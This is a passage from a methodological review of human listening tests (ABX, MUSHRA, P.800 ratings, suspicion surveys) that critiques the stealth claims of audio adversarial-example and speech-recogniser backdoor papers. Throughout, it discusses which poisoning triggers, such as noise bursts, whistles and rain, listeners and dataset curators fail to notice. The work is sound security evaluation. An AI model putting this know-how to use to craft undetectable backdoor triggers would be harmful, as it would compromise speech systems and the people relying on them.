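The choice of clips may have made the alterations harder to hear. In a separate check of the same 25 pairs, Kassis and Hengartner found five in which they couldn't understand the speech in either version. They also noted that these clips were full of machine-like artefacts. Small changes are probably easier to hear in clean natural speech, which most attackers would alter to make a poisoned sample.

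The test was also stricter than the attack required, because a bank employee investigating a disputed call would not have the unaltered synthetic clip to compare. Kassis and Hengartner acknowledge that the attacker only needs the employee to believe that the victim is speaking. An employee might believe this even if listeners in the ABX test could clearly tell the altered clip from the unaltered one. If listeners could not tell them apart, that still would not show that an employee would be fooled, because the synthetic speech might have sounded fake before they altered it.

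### Masked noise that people could still hear

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Qin and colleagues, also concerns adversarial examples, here ones that make a speech recogniser transcribe a sentence the attacker chooses. The listening results described earlier came from a louder version of the masked noise, intended to work despite room echoes. Qin and colleagues also tested a quieter version that works only if the recogniser receives the file directly.

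The researchers recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one of three 20-question experiments. Participants wore headphones and could replay the clips. The researchers excluded three people who got obvious questions wrong. One experiment played single clips to test whether they aroused suspicion, and the other two tested whether listeners could tell clips apart.

In the forced-choice experiment, participants knew that one clip was a modified version of the other and chose the one that sounded more natural. They chose the clean original over the masked version 66% of the time. If the researchers divided the questions about equally among the experiments and comparisons, this comparison received about 170 answers, and 66% is roughly four standard errors above chance. The answers weren't fully independent, but the result is hard to explain as guessing.

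The same experiment shows why an indirect comparison can mislead. Participants picked the clean original over an older attack with unshaped noise 82% of the time, and picked the masked version over that attack 83% of the time. The older noise was so easy to hear that almost any quieter version would have won, so these similar rates don't show that the masked version was as good as clean speech. A difference emerged when participants compared the masked version with the original directly.

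In the same-different experiment, participants called the clean and masked clips identical 76% of the time, and truly identical clips identical 85% of the time. The 76% alone is not strong evidence that people couldn't hear the noise, because it has to be compared with the 85%. The noise accounts for the difference of nine percentage points. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the participants' accuracy would have been 54.5%, compared with 66% in the forced choice. Both experiments tested the same attack, though with different listeners, so much of the gap probably comes from the task.

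Qin and colleagues note that participants scored only 16 percentage points above guessing, and describe the examples as effectively imperceptible. If people either hear the noise or guess, a score of 66% means they heard it on about a third of trials. The noise could fairly be called hard to notice, but "imperceptible" is too strong when listeners can compare it with the original.

Participants also became about 3% better at distinguishing the clips in the second half of the experiment, a statistically significant improvement after only ten questions. Someone who checks audio for a living would get far more practice, so a short test with new listeners may underestimate what an experienced auditor could hear.

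In the signal-detection model, a forced-choice accuracy of 66% corresponds to a d′ of 0.58 and an ABX accuracy of about 54%, which is the average that Kassis and Hengartner reported in the voice-spoofing study. They interpreted that result as guessing, but it is compatible with the sensitivity that produced a clear difference in the forced-choice study. The two studies used different attacks and recordings, so this does not show that their changes were equally audible.

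### Locating a backdoor trigger within a sentence

Unlike these attacks, *GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues, 2026) is a backdoor. It trains a speech recogniser to write an attacker's chosen word wherever a particular burst of noise occurs. The burst lasts about 0.4 seconds and covers one spoken word, so the attacker could change "denied" to "allowed" without altering the rest of the sentence. The noise is at least 22 dB below the speech, measured over the altered part alone, so its amplitude is at most about 8% of the speech's.

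Their listening test was not an ABX test, because participants did not hear a clean original. Twenty people each listened to 50 poisoned samples and tried to identify the altered word, choosing from the correct word, two other words from the clip, and "None". The 1,000 answers were as follows.

| Answer | Share of all answers | Share of answers that named a word |
|---|---|---|
| Altered word | 42.4% | 57.0% |
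| First other word | 17.3% | 23.3% |
| Second other word | 14.7% | 19.8% |
| None | 25.6% | – |

Nafez and colleagues describe 42.4% as only modestly above the 25% expected from uniform guessing among four options. Even against that baseline, listeners chose the altered word 1.7 times as often as expected. With 1,000 answers, the gap is nearly 13 standard errors if the answers are independent. Correlations between answers would reduce this figure, but they would have to be very strong to make the result compatible with guessing.

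The 25% baseline also assumes that someone who hears nothing is as likely to choose "None" as any particular word. But a cautious person might choose "None" every time and never be right, while someone who always names a word would be right a third of the time. No guessing strategy can average more than 33.3%, so 42.4% is higher than the average from guessing alone.

A fairer comparison leaves out the "None" answers, which mostly reflect how willing people were to name a word. Among the other answers, 57% were correct, against 33% expected from guessing. Each wrong word received 16% of all answers on average. If people who hadn't heard the trigger chose evenly among the three words, correct guesses made up another 16% of all answers. That leaves about 26% of all answers in which the listener located the trigger.

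This estimate is not the share of clips in which people heard something wrong, because a listener could hear the burst but attribute it to the neighbouring word, which would make 26% too low. But the researchers had told participants to look for a corrupted word, so the test doesn't show how many people would notice the burst while listening normally. Every clip was poisoned, so the test also can't show how often people would report an altered word in clean speech. Without that false-alarm rate, listeners' sensitivity can't be separated from their bias towards or against answering "None".

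People failed to identify the correct word in more than half of the trials, so it is reasonable to conclude that they couldn't locate the burst reliably. But they located it far more often than they would have by guessing, even without a clean copy for comparison. They would probably detect the difference more easily in an ABX test, where they could also hear the original.

Nafez and colleagues also tested intelligibility. After learning where the trigger was, participants rated the affected word clear or understandable in 94.7% of answers, and the average STOI score for 50 pairs of clips was 0.98. Neither result shows whether people can hear the noise over the word.

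The attacker could make the burst quieter and still succeed in most attempts. When Nafez and colleagues raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 22 to 30 dB, the attack success rate fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on one speech recogniser and from 82.7% to 75.9% on another. Repeating the listening test at 30 dB, with clean clips included, would show how much stealth the attacker gains by accepting the lower success rate.

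### ABX tests in backdoor research

Published ABX tests of audio backdoors are hard to find, and researchers use other methods even when they make claims about whether listeners can tell clean and poisoned audio apart. Xiong and colleagues report no listening test of their phase filter. Yao and colleagues played clean and poisoned samples together but asked participants to rate them. Each of their ten participants heard 30 pairs, so adding one ABX question per pair would have produced 300 answers. If those answers were independent and the listeners were guessing, that would probably have been enough to rule out an average accuracy of about 57%. If the 30 pairs covered several triggers, there would have been too few answers to do this for each trigger separately.

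Lan and colleagues' objection to similarity tests also applies to ABX tests, and it is a good one when the trigger is a whistle or a dog's bark. Listeners would match X correctly almost every time, but the researchers would not learn whether the sound was suspicious.

The objection is much weaker when an author claims that a trigger is inaudible or imperceptible. Xiong and colleagues' filter would suit an ABX test well, because it adds no recognisable sound and listeners may not know which version is the original. The researchers could include clips with sharp consonants, where a phase change is most likely to be audible, and report the scores for those clips separately. For an ultrasonic tone, an ABX test could also show whether the loudspeaker or file conversion had produced an unintended audible sound.

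## What do MUSHRA and opinion scores show?

Rating tests measure how much worse a poisoned sample sounds than its clean original, while an ABX test shows only whether listeners can tell the two apart. Engineers developed most rating tests to compare codecs and telephone networks, whose faults people can usually hear, so a high rating is only weak evidence that a trigger is inaudible.

### How MUSHRA works

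MUSHRA ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor") is a listening test from the ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (BS.1534, 2015). In each trial, the listener switches freely between several versions of one recording, usually about ten seconds long. One version, the open reference, is labelled as the original. The listener scores each of the others with a slider from 0 to 100, divided into five equal bands from "bad" to "excellent".

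The unlabelled versions include the recordings under test, a second copy of the original (the hidden reference) and two deliberately damaged copies (the anchors). The low anchor has almost nothing above 3.5 kHz, so it sounds about as muffled as a telephone call. The mid-range anchor keeps everything up to 7 kHz. A careful listener should give the hidden reference 100, and the instructions require at least one version to get that score.

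After the test, researchers exclude anyone who scored the hidden reference below 90, or the mid-range anchor above 90, on more than 15% of the recordings. The second rule can wrongly exclude careful listeners on the data that backdoor papers use. Speech recorded at 16,000 samples per second has no frequencies above 8 kHz, so the mid-range anchor loses only the top 1 kHz, where voices have little energy apart from sounds such as "s". Many careful listeners might therefore score it above 90. If more than a quarter of all listeners do, the ITU advises against excluding anyone for their anchor score on that recording.

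The ITU says that MUSHRA scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80, and warns that a test may be invalid if most scores are above 80. Such high scores may mean that the listeners lack experience, the recordings don't bring out the fault, or MUSHRA is the wrong test. This complicates stealth claims, because a trigger that listeners can barely hear should score above 80.

Scores also depend on what else is in the trial, since listeners compare the versions with one another as well as with the reference. A faint whistle might score 95 beside a harsh burst of noise but only 85 beside versions that sound like the original. Including much cruder triggers from earlier papers could therefore raise a new trigger's score.

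### The standard for small differences

To assess changes people can barely hear, engineers use BS.1116, the ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015). The listener hears a labelled original and two unlabelled clips, one of which is also the original. They grade both unlabelled clips from 1.0 (very annoying) to 5.0 (imperceptible), and should give 5.0 to whichever they think is the original.

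Researchers then subtract the original's grade from the altered clip's. If the listener gives the altered clip 4.6 and the original 5.0, the difference is −0.4. If the listener confuses the two and swaps the grades, it is +0.4. A listener who is guessing will average about zero over many trials, so the grades show both whether the listener can detect the change and how much it bothers them.

BS.1116 is more demanding than MUSHRA. It calls for expert listeners, limits sessions to 20 to 30 minutes, and requires breaks at least as long as the sessions. In MUSHRA, a trial can contain up to 12 versions, and listeners tend to start by sorting them roughly by quality. That works well for obvious faults, but listeners may pay little attention to a faint difference between the two best versions.

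### A worked example

In an invented example, 20 listeners take a MUSHRA test of recordings with a faint whistle. The hidden reference averages 96, the poisoned version 91, the mid-range anchor 68 and the low anchor 32.

The researchers first calculate the gap between the hidden reference and the poisoned version for each listener. The average gap is 5 points. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 9, the 95% confidence interval is

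5 ± 2.09 × 9 / √20 = 5 ± 4.2

or 0.8 to 9.2 points. This excludes zero, so it is fairly good evidence that at least some listeners heard the whistle. An author who described the trigger as imperceptible because 91 counts as "excellent" would be wrong.

Separate confidence intervals for the two averages could hide this result because they don't account for the same people rating both versions. The intervals might run from 93 to 99 for the hidden reference and from 87 to 95 for the poisoned version, and this overlap would make the gap look like chance.

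The gap doesn't show how many people heard the whistle. If five listeners marked the recording with the whistle down by 20 points and the other 15 heard no difference, the average gap would be 5 and the standard deviation 8.9, almost the same as in the example. The gap also can't be converted into an ABX score, because someone who hears the whistle clearly may think it hardly affects the quality.

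The anchor scores show that the listeners used the scale sensibly and could hear a loss of high frequencies, but not that they could hear a faint whistle. If the anchors had scored 94 and 85, the listeners would probably have been inattentive or using poor equipment, and even a gap of zero would have meant little.

Now suppose the hidden reference and the poisoned version both average 94, with the same spread. The confidence interval for the gap is −4.2 to 4.2. If two of the 20 listeners could hear the whistle and marked it down by 20 points, the expected gap would be 2 points, which is within that interval. As with ABX, a claim of inaudibility needs an equivalence test with a limit chosen in advance.

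MUSHRA's exclusion rules can bias this comparison. Suppose nobody can hear the whistle, but some listeners feel obliged to find a fault, so for each recording they pick either the hidden reference or the poisoned version at random and score it 85. In a test with six recordings, one low score for the hidden reference is 17% of the total, which is enough to exclude the listener. The only guessers who remain are those who happened to mark down the poisoned version all six times, and their scores make the whistle seem audible. Researchers can avoid this by screening listeners with separate recordings that don't contain the trigger.

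BS.1116 carries a similar risk because researchers keep only the listeners whose grades show that they weren't guessing. The ITU suggests leaving recordings with no apparent audible change out of this check, which gives more weight to faults already known to be audible.

### Opinion scores

The ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (P.800, 1996) covers listening tests for telephone speech and includes three ways to rate a recording.

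| Method | What the listener hears | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute category rating | One clip | 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) |
| Degradation category rating | The original, then the other version | 1 (very annoying) to 5 (inaudible degradation) |
| Comparison category rating | Both versions, in random order | −3 (second much worse) to 3 (second much better) |

Averaging absolute ratings gives the mean opinion score that PESQ and the learned predictors estimate. Degradation ratings come closer to testing whether listeners can tell the clips apart, because the listener hears the original first and a 5 means they heard no degradation. But the listener knows which clip is altered and may mark it down because they expect a fault. Researchers can measure this effect by including pairs in which both clips are the original.

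In comparison rating tests, listeners don't know which clip is which, but their scores can fail to show a change that they hear and don't mind. A listener who notices a higher pitch and thinks it neither better nor worse should answer 0, the same as one who hears no change. If half the listeners prefer the higher voice and half prefer the lower one, the average is also close to 0.

Telephone engineers have long tested detection separately from quality ratings. The ITU's 1993 edition of *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* has one annex for detectability tests and others for absolute and degradation ratings. TTC's Japanese edition of P.800, which has the same title, also lists tests for the smallest degradation people can detect.

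The 0-to-5 ratings that Yao and colleagues collected don't fit any of the three methods. Even the clean speech averaged well below 5, which suggests that people were rating how good each clip sounded rather than how far it differed from the original.

The ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), or P.808, adapts all three methods for online participants, who listen on their own devices in their own surroundings. The ITU describes such tests as complementary to laboratory tests. *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (Naderi and Cutler, 2020) provides free software for running P.808 tests. Crowdsourcing makes it practical to recruit hundreds of listeners, which reduces random error, but the larger sample doesn't help if most of them use laptop speakers that can't reproduce the trigger.

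### Using MUSHRA to show that noise is audible

None of the backdoor studies described so far used MUSHRA, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a standard-conforming MUSHRA test of an audio backdoor.

*Dompteur* reports a MUSHRA test of adversarial examples. Its defence removes inaudible sounds before the audio reaches the speech recogniser, so an attacker has to use audible noise. At the strongest setting tested with listeners, the average segmental signal-to-noise ratio for speech was negative, meaning that the noise was typically stronger than the speech, and MUSHRA suits differences of this size.

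The researchers recruited 355 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person rated six sets of recordings, two each of speech, music and birdsong. A set contained the original, an anchor, an adversarial example made for an unprotected recogniser, and three made against the defence at different strengths. For each set, the researchers chose the recording whose adversarial example against the strongest defence had the least noise, which made their claim harder to prove.

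The researchers replaced the standard low-pass anchors with a noisy one. They combined the noise from the three examples made for the defence and added it to the original, keeping the signal-to-noise ratio at least 6 dB below that of any adversarial example in the set. A low-pass anchor would have sounded muffled and been easy to identify, while the noisy one sounded like a worse version of the other recordings. The change was sensible, but it means the test didn't strictly follow the MUSHRA standard.

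The main result was that the average scores of the six versions differed by more than chance would explain (analysis of variance, F(5, 12,780) = 8,335.6, p < 0.001). These differences accounted for 76.5% of the variation in scores. The researchers concluded that the defence had forced the noise into the audible range.

The conclusion is plausible, but this result doesn't establish it. The six versions included the original and a deliberately noisy anchor, and the researchers excluded everyone who couldn't tell those two apart. The analysis would therefore have found a significant difference even if all the adversarial noise had been inaudible. It also appears to treat the 12,780 ratings as independent, although each person gave 36 of them. Correcting that would probably not change the result, because the differences are so large.

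A second analysis provides better evidence. The researchers fitted a straight line to predict the score from the version number, which explained about 82% of the variation for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. If they numbered the versions from the original to the anchor, the scores must have fallen fairly steadily along the sequence. If only the anchor had sounded worse, the line could have explained at most 43% of the variation, so listeners must have marked down at least some of the adversarial examples.

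The paper shows the scores for the individual versions only in a plot, and only for listeners who used loudspeakers. The average gap between the hidden reference and each adversarial example, with a confidence interval, would have been a more direct answer to the question.

### Different questions about the same attacks

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, asked 25 colleagues and friends several kinds of question about the same four attacks, which were again adversarial examples, not backdoors. The baseline attack limited the overall size of the noise. The second shaped the noise so that the speech would mask it, the third was meant to survive room echoes, and the fourth combined the two approaches. The table shows the answers and the average signal-to-noise ratio of each attack.

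| Measure | Original | Baseline | Echo-resistant | Masked | Masked and echo-resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called clean when played alone | 82% | 14% | 2% | 36% | 6% |
| Called identical to the original | 90% | 0% | – | 44% | 0% |
| Original correctly chosen from a pair | – | 80% | – | 80% | 86% |
| Average quality rank (1 is best) | – | 2.58 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 2.56 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | – | 22.7 dB | 15.6 dB | 7.1 dB | 3.6 dB |

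The 44% is a share of answers, though Ettenhofer and colleagues interpret it as the share of participants who couldn't tell the masked version from the original. Listeners can also answer "identical" when they are merely unsure. When they had to choose the original from a pair, they were right 80% of the time. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't hear the noise, they heard it in about 60% of those trials.

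Asking people to pick the original is an imperfect test of whether they can tell two clips apart. Nobody called the baseline version identical to the original, yet people picked the wrong clip 20% of the time. Different recordings may account for some of this discrepancy, but some people probably heard a difference and had to guess which clip was the original.

Each percentage in the first three rows probably comes from 50 answers about only two clips or pairs, so an unusual recording could change it considerably. The ranking question used four recordings, and each person ranked the versions of two. Listeners clearly favoured the masked version, but a ranking can't show that it sounded like the original, because one version has to come first.

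The masked version also had the second-lowest signal-to-noise ratio. Relative to the speech, its noise had about 37 times as much energy as the baseline noise, yet listeners preferred the masked version. The paper's abstract describes the masked attacks as improving the signal-to-noise ratio, but its figures show the reverse on the usual scale.

Finally, each person transcribed either the original or one of the other four versions. Everyone wrote down the spoken words correctly, even though listeners had called the echo-resistant version clean only 2% of the time. Three people noticed other words in the background, and one of them identified "please" from the hidden command "Please open the door".

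Participants played the clips in an embedded SoundCloud player, which adds some uncertainty. The player displayed a small waveform, so they may have seen some differences as well as heard them. SoundCloud also compresses the audio it streams. Compression often discards sounds that the speech should mask, so it may have removed some of the noise in the masked version before anyone heard it.

### Listening conditions and controls

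Poor listening conditions usually make a trigger harder to hear, so a crowdsourced test can be convincing when listeners do hear it. If they don't, the trigger may be inaudible or the test may be too insensitive, so the researchers need to show that their listeners could have heard a small change.

The ITU notes that headphones and loudspeakers each make certain faults easier to hear, and recommends choosing between them after a preliminary test. In *Dompteur*, headphone users gave slightly higher scores for speech and birdsong, but the difference for music wasn't significant. MUSHRA requires everyone in a test to use the same type of equipment, but participants could choose theirs in both *Dompteur* and the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues.

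The files and equipment must also reproduce the trigger. A small laptop speaker may lose a low hum, and converting a file to a lower sampling rate may remove a high-pitched beep. Volume also affects whether people hear the trigger. Someone at home may turn speech down to a comfortable level at which a faint trigger is inaudible, while an auditor can turn it up. BS.1116 sets a standard playback level and a strict limit on background noise, even for headphone listening.

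Listeners need normal hearing at the frequencies where the trigger occurs. The listeners in *Dompteur* were about 42 on average, an age at which many people have lost some high-frequency hearing. In the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues, 72% of the participants were between 21 and 30, which the researchers considered an advantage for estimating how much people could hear. Neither study reports a hearing test.

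BS.1116 lets listeners hear the recordings before the test and discuss the faults in small groups. The ITU says this training can turn some people who do poorly at first into experts for that test.

The choice of recordings is just as important. Under both standards, researchers should look for material that makes the fault easier to hear, such as clips with quiet pauses if the trigger is a whistle. A test with only noisy recordings could make the whistle seem inaudible.

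A good control is a change that expert listeners are known to hear but untrained ones often miss. If every listener detects the control but not the trigger, the ITU accepts this as evidence that the trigger is inaudible to those listeners. The anchor in *Dompteur* was too noisy for this, since someone could identify it and still miss a faint sound.

For an additive trigger, researchers could use louder versions of the same sound as controls. To test whether a whistle is inaudible at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, they could include trials at 20 and 30 dB, after checking that trained listeners can hear the whistle at those levels. If participants hear it at 30 dB but not at 40 dB, the result is evidence that the whistle is inaudible at 40 dB. If they also miss it at 20 dB, the test was probably too insensitive to support any claim about 40 dB.

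## What do listeners notice without a clean copy to compare?

In ABX and rating tests, listeners can hear the clean original, but a data curator or a bystander hears only the poisoned sample and has to decide whether anything is wrong with it. To measure this, researchers play single clips and ask whether each sounds clean, natural or abnormal. The answers depend on the trigger, but also on what listeners expect to find, which sounds belong in the recording, and how often they have already heard the same sound.

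### Hits and false alarms

In a suspicion survey, a hit is a poisoned sample that the listener flags, and a false alarm is a flagged clean sample. Listeners flag some clean samples because ordinary recordings contain coughs, hum and words that start too early, so a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. If listeners flag 30% of both the poisoned and the clean samples, the trigger has not aroused any extra suspicion.

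Expectation shifts response bias, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rise or fall together. A listener with a d′ of 1 who normally flags 5% of clean clips should flag 26% of poisoned ones. After a warning that somebody may have tampered with the data, the same listener might flag 30% of clean clips and 68% of poisoned ones. An author who reported only the hit rate could therefore judge the same trigger stealthy or obvious, depending on whether listeners had been warned.

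Context and repetition also affect whether listeners notice a trigger. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024), which describes a backdoor in the speech recogniser Whisper, uses trigger sounds that could plausibly occur where the system operates, such as a forklift's reversing alarm. The same alarm would seem odd in an audiobook, or if it recurred in ten unrelated recordings.

### The "clean or suspicious" study

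Lan and colleagues ran a suspicion survey to compare FlowMur's noise clip with a whistle. They recruited 20 volunteers, ten men and ten women, through a campus forum and briefly explained backdoor attacks to them. The volunteers then heard single clips and labelled each one "clean", "suspicious" or "unsure".

Each of the two tasks had 100 clips, 70 of them clean. In one task, the remaining 30 clips contained FlowMur's noise, ten each at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 30 and 40 dB. In the other task, ten clips contained the noise at 30 dB, ten had a whistle at a fixed position, and ten had a whistle at a random position. Twenty volunteers gave 2,000 answers in each task, 1,400 about clean clips and 200 about each kind of poisoned clip.

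| Clips | "Clean" | "Suspicious" | "Unsure" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 78.4% | – | – | – |
| FlowMur, 20 dB | 32% | 62% | 6% | 1.25 |
| FlowMur, 30 dB | 68% | – | – | 0.32 |
| FlowMur, 40 dB | 72% | – | – | 0.20 |
| Whistle, fixed position | 19.5% | 34% | 46.5% | 1.65 |
| Whistle, random position | 18% | 37.5% | 44.5% | 1.70 |

The shares marked with a dash do not appear in the paper's text. The d′ estimates count every answer other than "clean" as a flag, which makes the false-alarm rate 21.6%. These estimates are rough because they pool people who may have used the three answers differently.

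Lan and colleagues concluded that people easily hear the noise at 20 dB, but that it is well hidden at 30 and 40 dB, where the results are "close to the baseline" for clean clips. They describe the percentages as shares of participants, but the figures are shares of answers.

The clean clips scored 78.4% in both tasks, and FlowMur at 30 dB scored 68% in both. Two separate sets of answers would rarely match exactly on both scores, so the researchers may have used the same answers twice. If they did, the second task doesn't independently confirm the first.

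### Is 68% close to 78.4%?

If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two percentages would be

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 200 + 0.784 × 0.216 / 1,400) ≈ 0.035

The gap of 10.4 percentage points is three times as large. Its 95% confidence interval is 3.6 to 17.2 points, so guessing alone is unlikely to explain it.

The same 20 people gave all the answers, so the answers were not independent. But everyone judged both clean and poisoned clips, so someone who is reluctant to answer "clean" lowers both percentages, and much of the effect cancels out. The small number of clips is a bigger concern. All 200 answers about FlowMur at 30 dB concern the same ten recordings, and a few of those might have sounded odd even without the noise. If answers about the same clip have a correlation of 0.05, the gap shrinks to about 2.1 standard errors, and with a correlation of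 0.1 it shrinks to about 1.8.

The evidence that the noise aroused suspicion is therefore somewhere between suggestive and strong. Either way, the results don't show that FlowMur clips are as unsuspicious as clean ones. Showing that would take an equivalence test, and a confidence interval that reaches 17 points would fail one with any strict limit. At 40 dB, the gap is 6.4 points and the interval runs from about zero to 13, so we can't tell from the study whether the quieter noise aroused less suspicion or none.

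If volunteers who noticed the noise never answered "clean", and the rest treated the clip like any other, then volunteers noticed the noise 59% of the time at 20 dB, 13% at 30 dB and 8% at 40 dB. These estimates support the statement in the paper's abstract that participants do not easily detect the triggers, but not the word "imperceptible", which Lan and colleagues also use, because a volunteer could hear a faint hiss, think nothing of it and answer "clean".

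Judgements like these would give a curator little help. In a set of 1,000 clips, 7% of which contain FlowMur's noise at 30 dB, a curator who flagged clips at the volunteers' average rates would flag about 22 of the 70 poisoned clips and 201 of the 930 clean ones. Only about one flagged clip in ten would be poisoned, which is barely better than the 7% expected from picking clips at random.

The result applies only to noise mixed into a file, which is the kind of clip a curator would hear. Lan and colleagues also attacked live speech by playing the trigger through a phone while people spoke to the system. By default, they set both the trigger and the speech to 55 dB, about the volume of normal conversation, so bystanders would hear a noise roughly as loud as the speech. The volunteers had called most clips suspicious even when the noise was 20 dB weaker than the speech. Turning the trigger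 down to 45 dB cut the attack success rate from 81% to 58%. The survey therefore gives an attacker no reason to expect that people in the room would miss the trigger.

### The briefing and the share of poisoned clips

The volunteers knew about backdoor attacks, so they had a reason to distrust what they heard, which probably raised both hits and false alarms. An ordinary curator checking for bad microphones and wrong labels might flag fewer clips, both poisoned and clean. Someone who had heard an example of a particular attack and was listening for it might do much better than the volunteers. The survey's results are interpretable despite the briefing because it included clean clips. This is its main advantage over Nafez and colleagues' localisation test, where every clip was poisoned.

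The volunteers' false-alarm rate was not unusual. Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners, most of whom used headphones in quiet places, also failed to label about a fifth of the original recordings as clean.

Lan and colleagues wanted clean samples to vastly outnumber poisoned ones, as they would in a real dataset, but the ratio was only seven to three. At FlowMur's default poisoning rate, a curator who sampled from a whole ten-word set would hear far fewer poisoned samples than the volunteers did. People tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, as with weapons in luggage scans, so this curator might also detect a smaller share of the poisoned samples.

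A curator who checked the set one word at a time would have a better chance of noticing the trigger, because 70% of the target word's recordings contain it. At the survey's rates for FlowMur's noise, 29% of the target word's clips would seem less than clean, compared with 22% for any other word. The curator would have to judge about 440 clips of each word for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so the noise is hard to find by listening even when the curator checks the right word. With the fixed whistle, the shares would be 63% and 22%, and about 15 clips of each word would be enough.

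### Why did the whistle fail?

Lan and colleagues' volunteers called the whistled clips clean less than a fifth of the time, although the researchers had argued that a whistle need not be suspicious. The researchers suggest that people notice even a common sound when they hear it often (the volunteers heard 20 whistles in 100 clips), and that the 30% share of poisoned clips may have contributed.

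This explanation is plausible, but the totals can't confirm it. A whistle might also seem odd the first time someone hears it, because it takes up much of a one-second recording of a single word and the volunteers were expecting tampering. The whistle may also have been much louder than FlowMur's trigger, as the description of the survey gives a signal-to-noise ratio for FlowMur's clips but not for the whistled ones.

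Listing the answers in the order the volunteers heard the clips would help to separate these explanations. If repetition was the cause, the volunteers should have called the first whistled clip clean about as often as a clip without a trigger, and become more suspicious later. A better test would play each person only one whistled clip among many clean ones. Each person would then give only one useful answer, so the researchers would need a few hundred people, which is feasible online.

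Nearly half the answers about whistled clips were "unsure", compared with 6% for FlowMur's noise at 20 dB. This is what one would expect if people heard the whistle clearly but couldn't decide whether it was a fault. Which trigger is stealthier depends on how a curator treats clips they are unsure about. A curator who keeps only clips that seem clean would discard about four-fifths of the whistled clips and two-thirds of those with the 20 dB noise. If the curator instead discards only clips that seem suspicious, they would remove about 36% of the whistled clips and 62% of the noisy ones, so the whistle would be stealthier.

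### Can an audible sound pass as ordinary?

Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) proposed the whistle as a trigger, along with rain and birdsong, in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*. They argued that such sounds do not attract attention because they are ordinary. They also argued that a natural sound can set off the backdoor by itself, so the attacker doesn't have to risk being seen playing one.

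The experiments tested how well the triggers worked, but not what people thought of them. In the main experiments, the trigger sound lasted as long as the recording. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time with the rain shortened to a tenth of a second, and more than 85% of the time with the rain reduced to a tenth of its original amplitude. An attacker could therefore make the sound much less prominent. We don't know whether people would then overlook it, because a very short burst of rain might no longer sound like rain.

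Xin and colleagues concede that common sounds such as rain and whistles are easier to detect than rare ones such as thunder, but they don't say who would detect them. A curator would presumably find thunder behind a one-word command stranger than rain, so the remark makes more sense if it refers to the model's user. If it rains often and the model gives the same wrong answer each time, the user may connect the two without finding the sound suspicious. *Hidden in Plain Sound* also notes that an environmental sound could trigger the backdoor by chance.

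According to Lan and colleagues, earlier work on triggers that attackers add to every recording, including birdsong, ambient noise and ultrasound, did not study human listeners. Their own whistle result is therefore the best listening evidence on whether everyday sounds make stealthy backdoor triggers, and it suggests they do not. The evidence that they do comes mainly from adversarial audio, where researchers have asked people to distinguish between hearing a sound and finding it strange.

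In *PhantomSound* (2023), twenty volunteers, most of them at home, listened to six attack sounds from four distances while pretending to talk to a voice assistant. They could report hearing normal noise, something strange, or words they understood. Most could hear the sounds from close by, but fewer than half found them abnormal, and this share fell with distance. Giving the volunteers something else to do was a good choice, because a bystander is rarely listening for an attack. But some people might also find a harmless noise, such as a passing car, abnormal in this setting, and the share who do would be the right comparison.

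Listeners' explanations can be just as informative. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people judged each of six altered recordings. For one recording, 32% of the listeners said they had noticed something abnormal, with comments that the music seemed fuzzy and that there were birds in the background. The recording that most often seemed abnormal reminded people of a bad phone or Skype connection. These listeners attributed the alterations to innocent causes even though the researchers had told them to listen for attacks.

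The results suggest that listeners sometimes heard the alterations but rarely suspected an attack. About a third of the listeners noticed something in one of the better examples, and with only 25 people, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 52%. The paper's conclusion that people can hardly notice the alterations is therefore too strong.

The answers offered to listeners can change the result. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, a 2024 paper on commands hidden in songs, offered "normal audio", "noisy audio" and "audio with background speech". When the songs came from a loudspeaker, 13.16% of the answers were "normal", 71.58% were "noisy" and 15.26% were "background speech". Listeners identified only 3.68% of the commands, even after replaying the songs.

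An author could report a stealth rate of 13%, 85% or 96% from the same answers, depending on whether the attack fails when people hear noise, hear speech or understand the command. Noise may not matter in a song on the radio, because people are used to poor reception, but it would matter a great deal to a curator who rejects noisy recordings. If a survey offered only "clean" and "suspicious" as answers, listeners would have to decide for themselves which standard to apply.

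### Hearing a sound without noticing it

People may overlook sounds they can hear because their attention is elsewhere. In *Hearing Without Noticing?*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that stealth depends on more than volume, because people attend to only part of what they hear. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is about commands hidden in music, not backdoors.

They find that the surrounding sound and the texture of a disturbance both affect whether listeners notice it. A small disturbance stands out in soft piano music but may go unnoticed in dense electronic music, and irregular peaks are more noticeable than smooth noise. Their attack selects music that covers the command well and penalises sharp irregularities in the added noise.

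In a study of 200 people, 55.6% perceived the attack as benign audio when it came through a loudspeaker. *Hearing Without Noticing?* describes this as an improvement of more than 20% on existing methods. 10.37% detected speech, compared with more than 43% for a baseline attack. A difference this large suggests that the choice of music and the smoother noise helped.

Xu and colleagues also say that 55.6% of the participants could not distinguish the attack from benign music, but people who call a clip normal, and so don't find it suspicious, might still be able to tell it from the unaltered music in a direct comparison. We also can't tell how much suspicion the attack added without knowing how often people called unaltered music normal. The simple model used above would imply that the attack changed the answer on about 30% of hearings if they did so 80% of the time, and about 41% if they did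 so 95% of the time.

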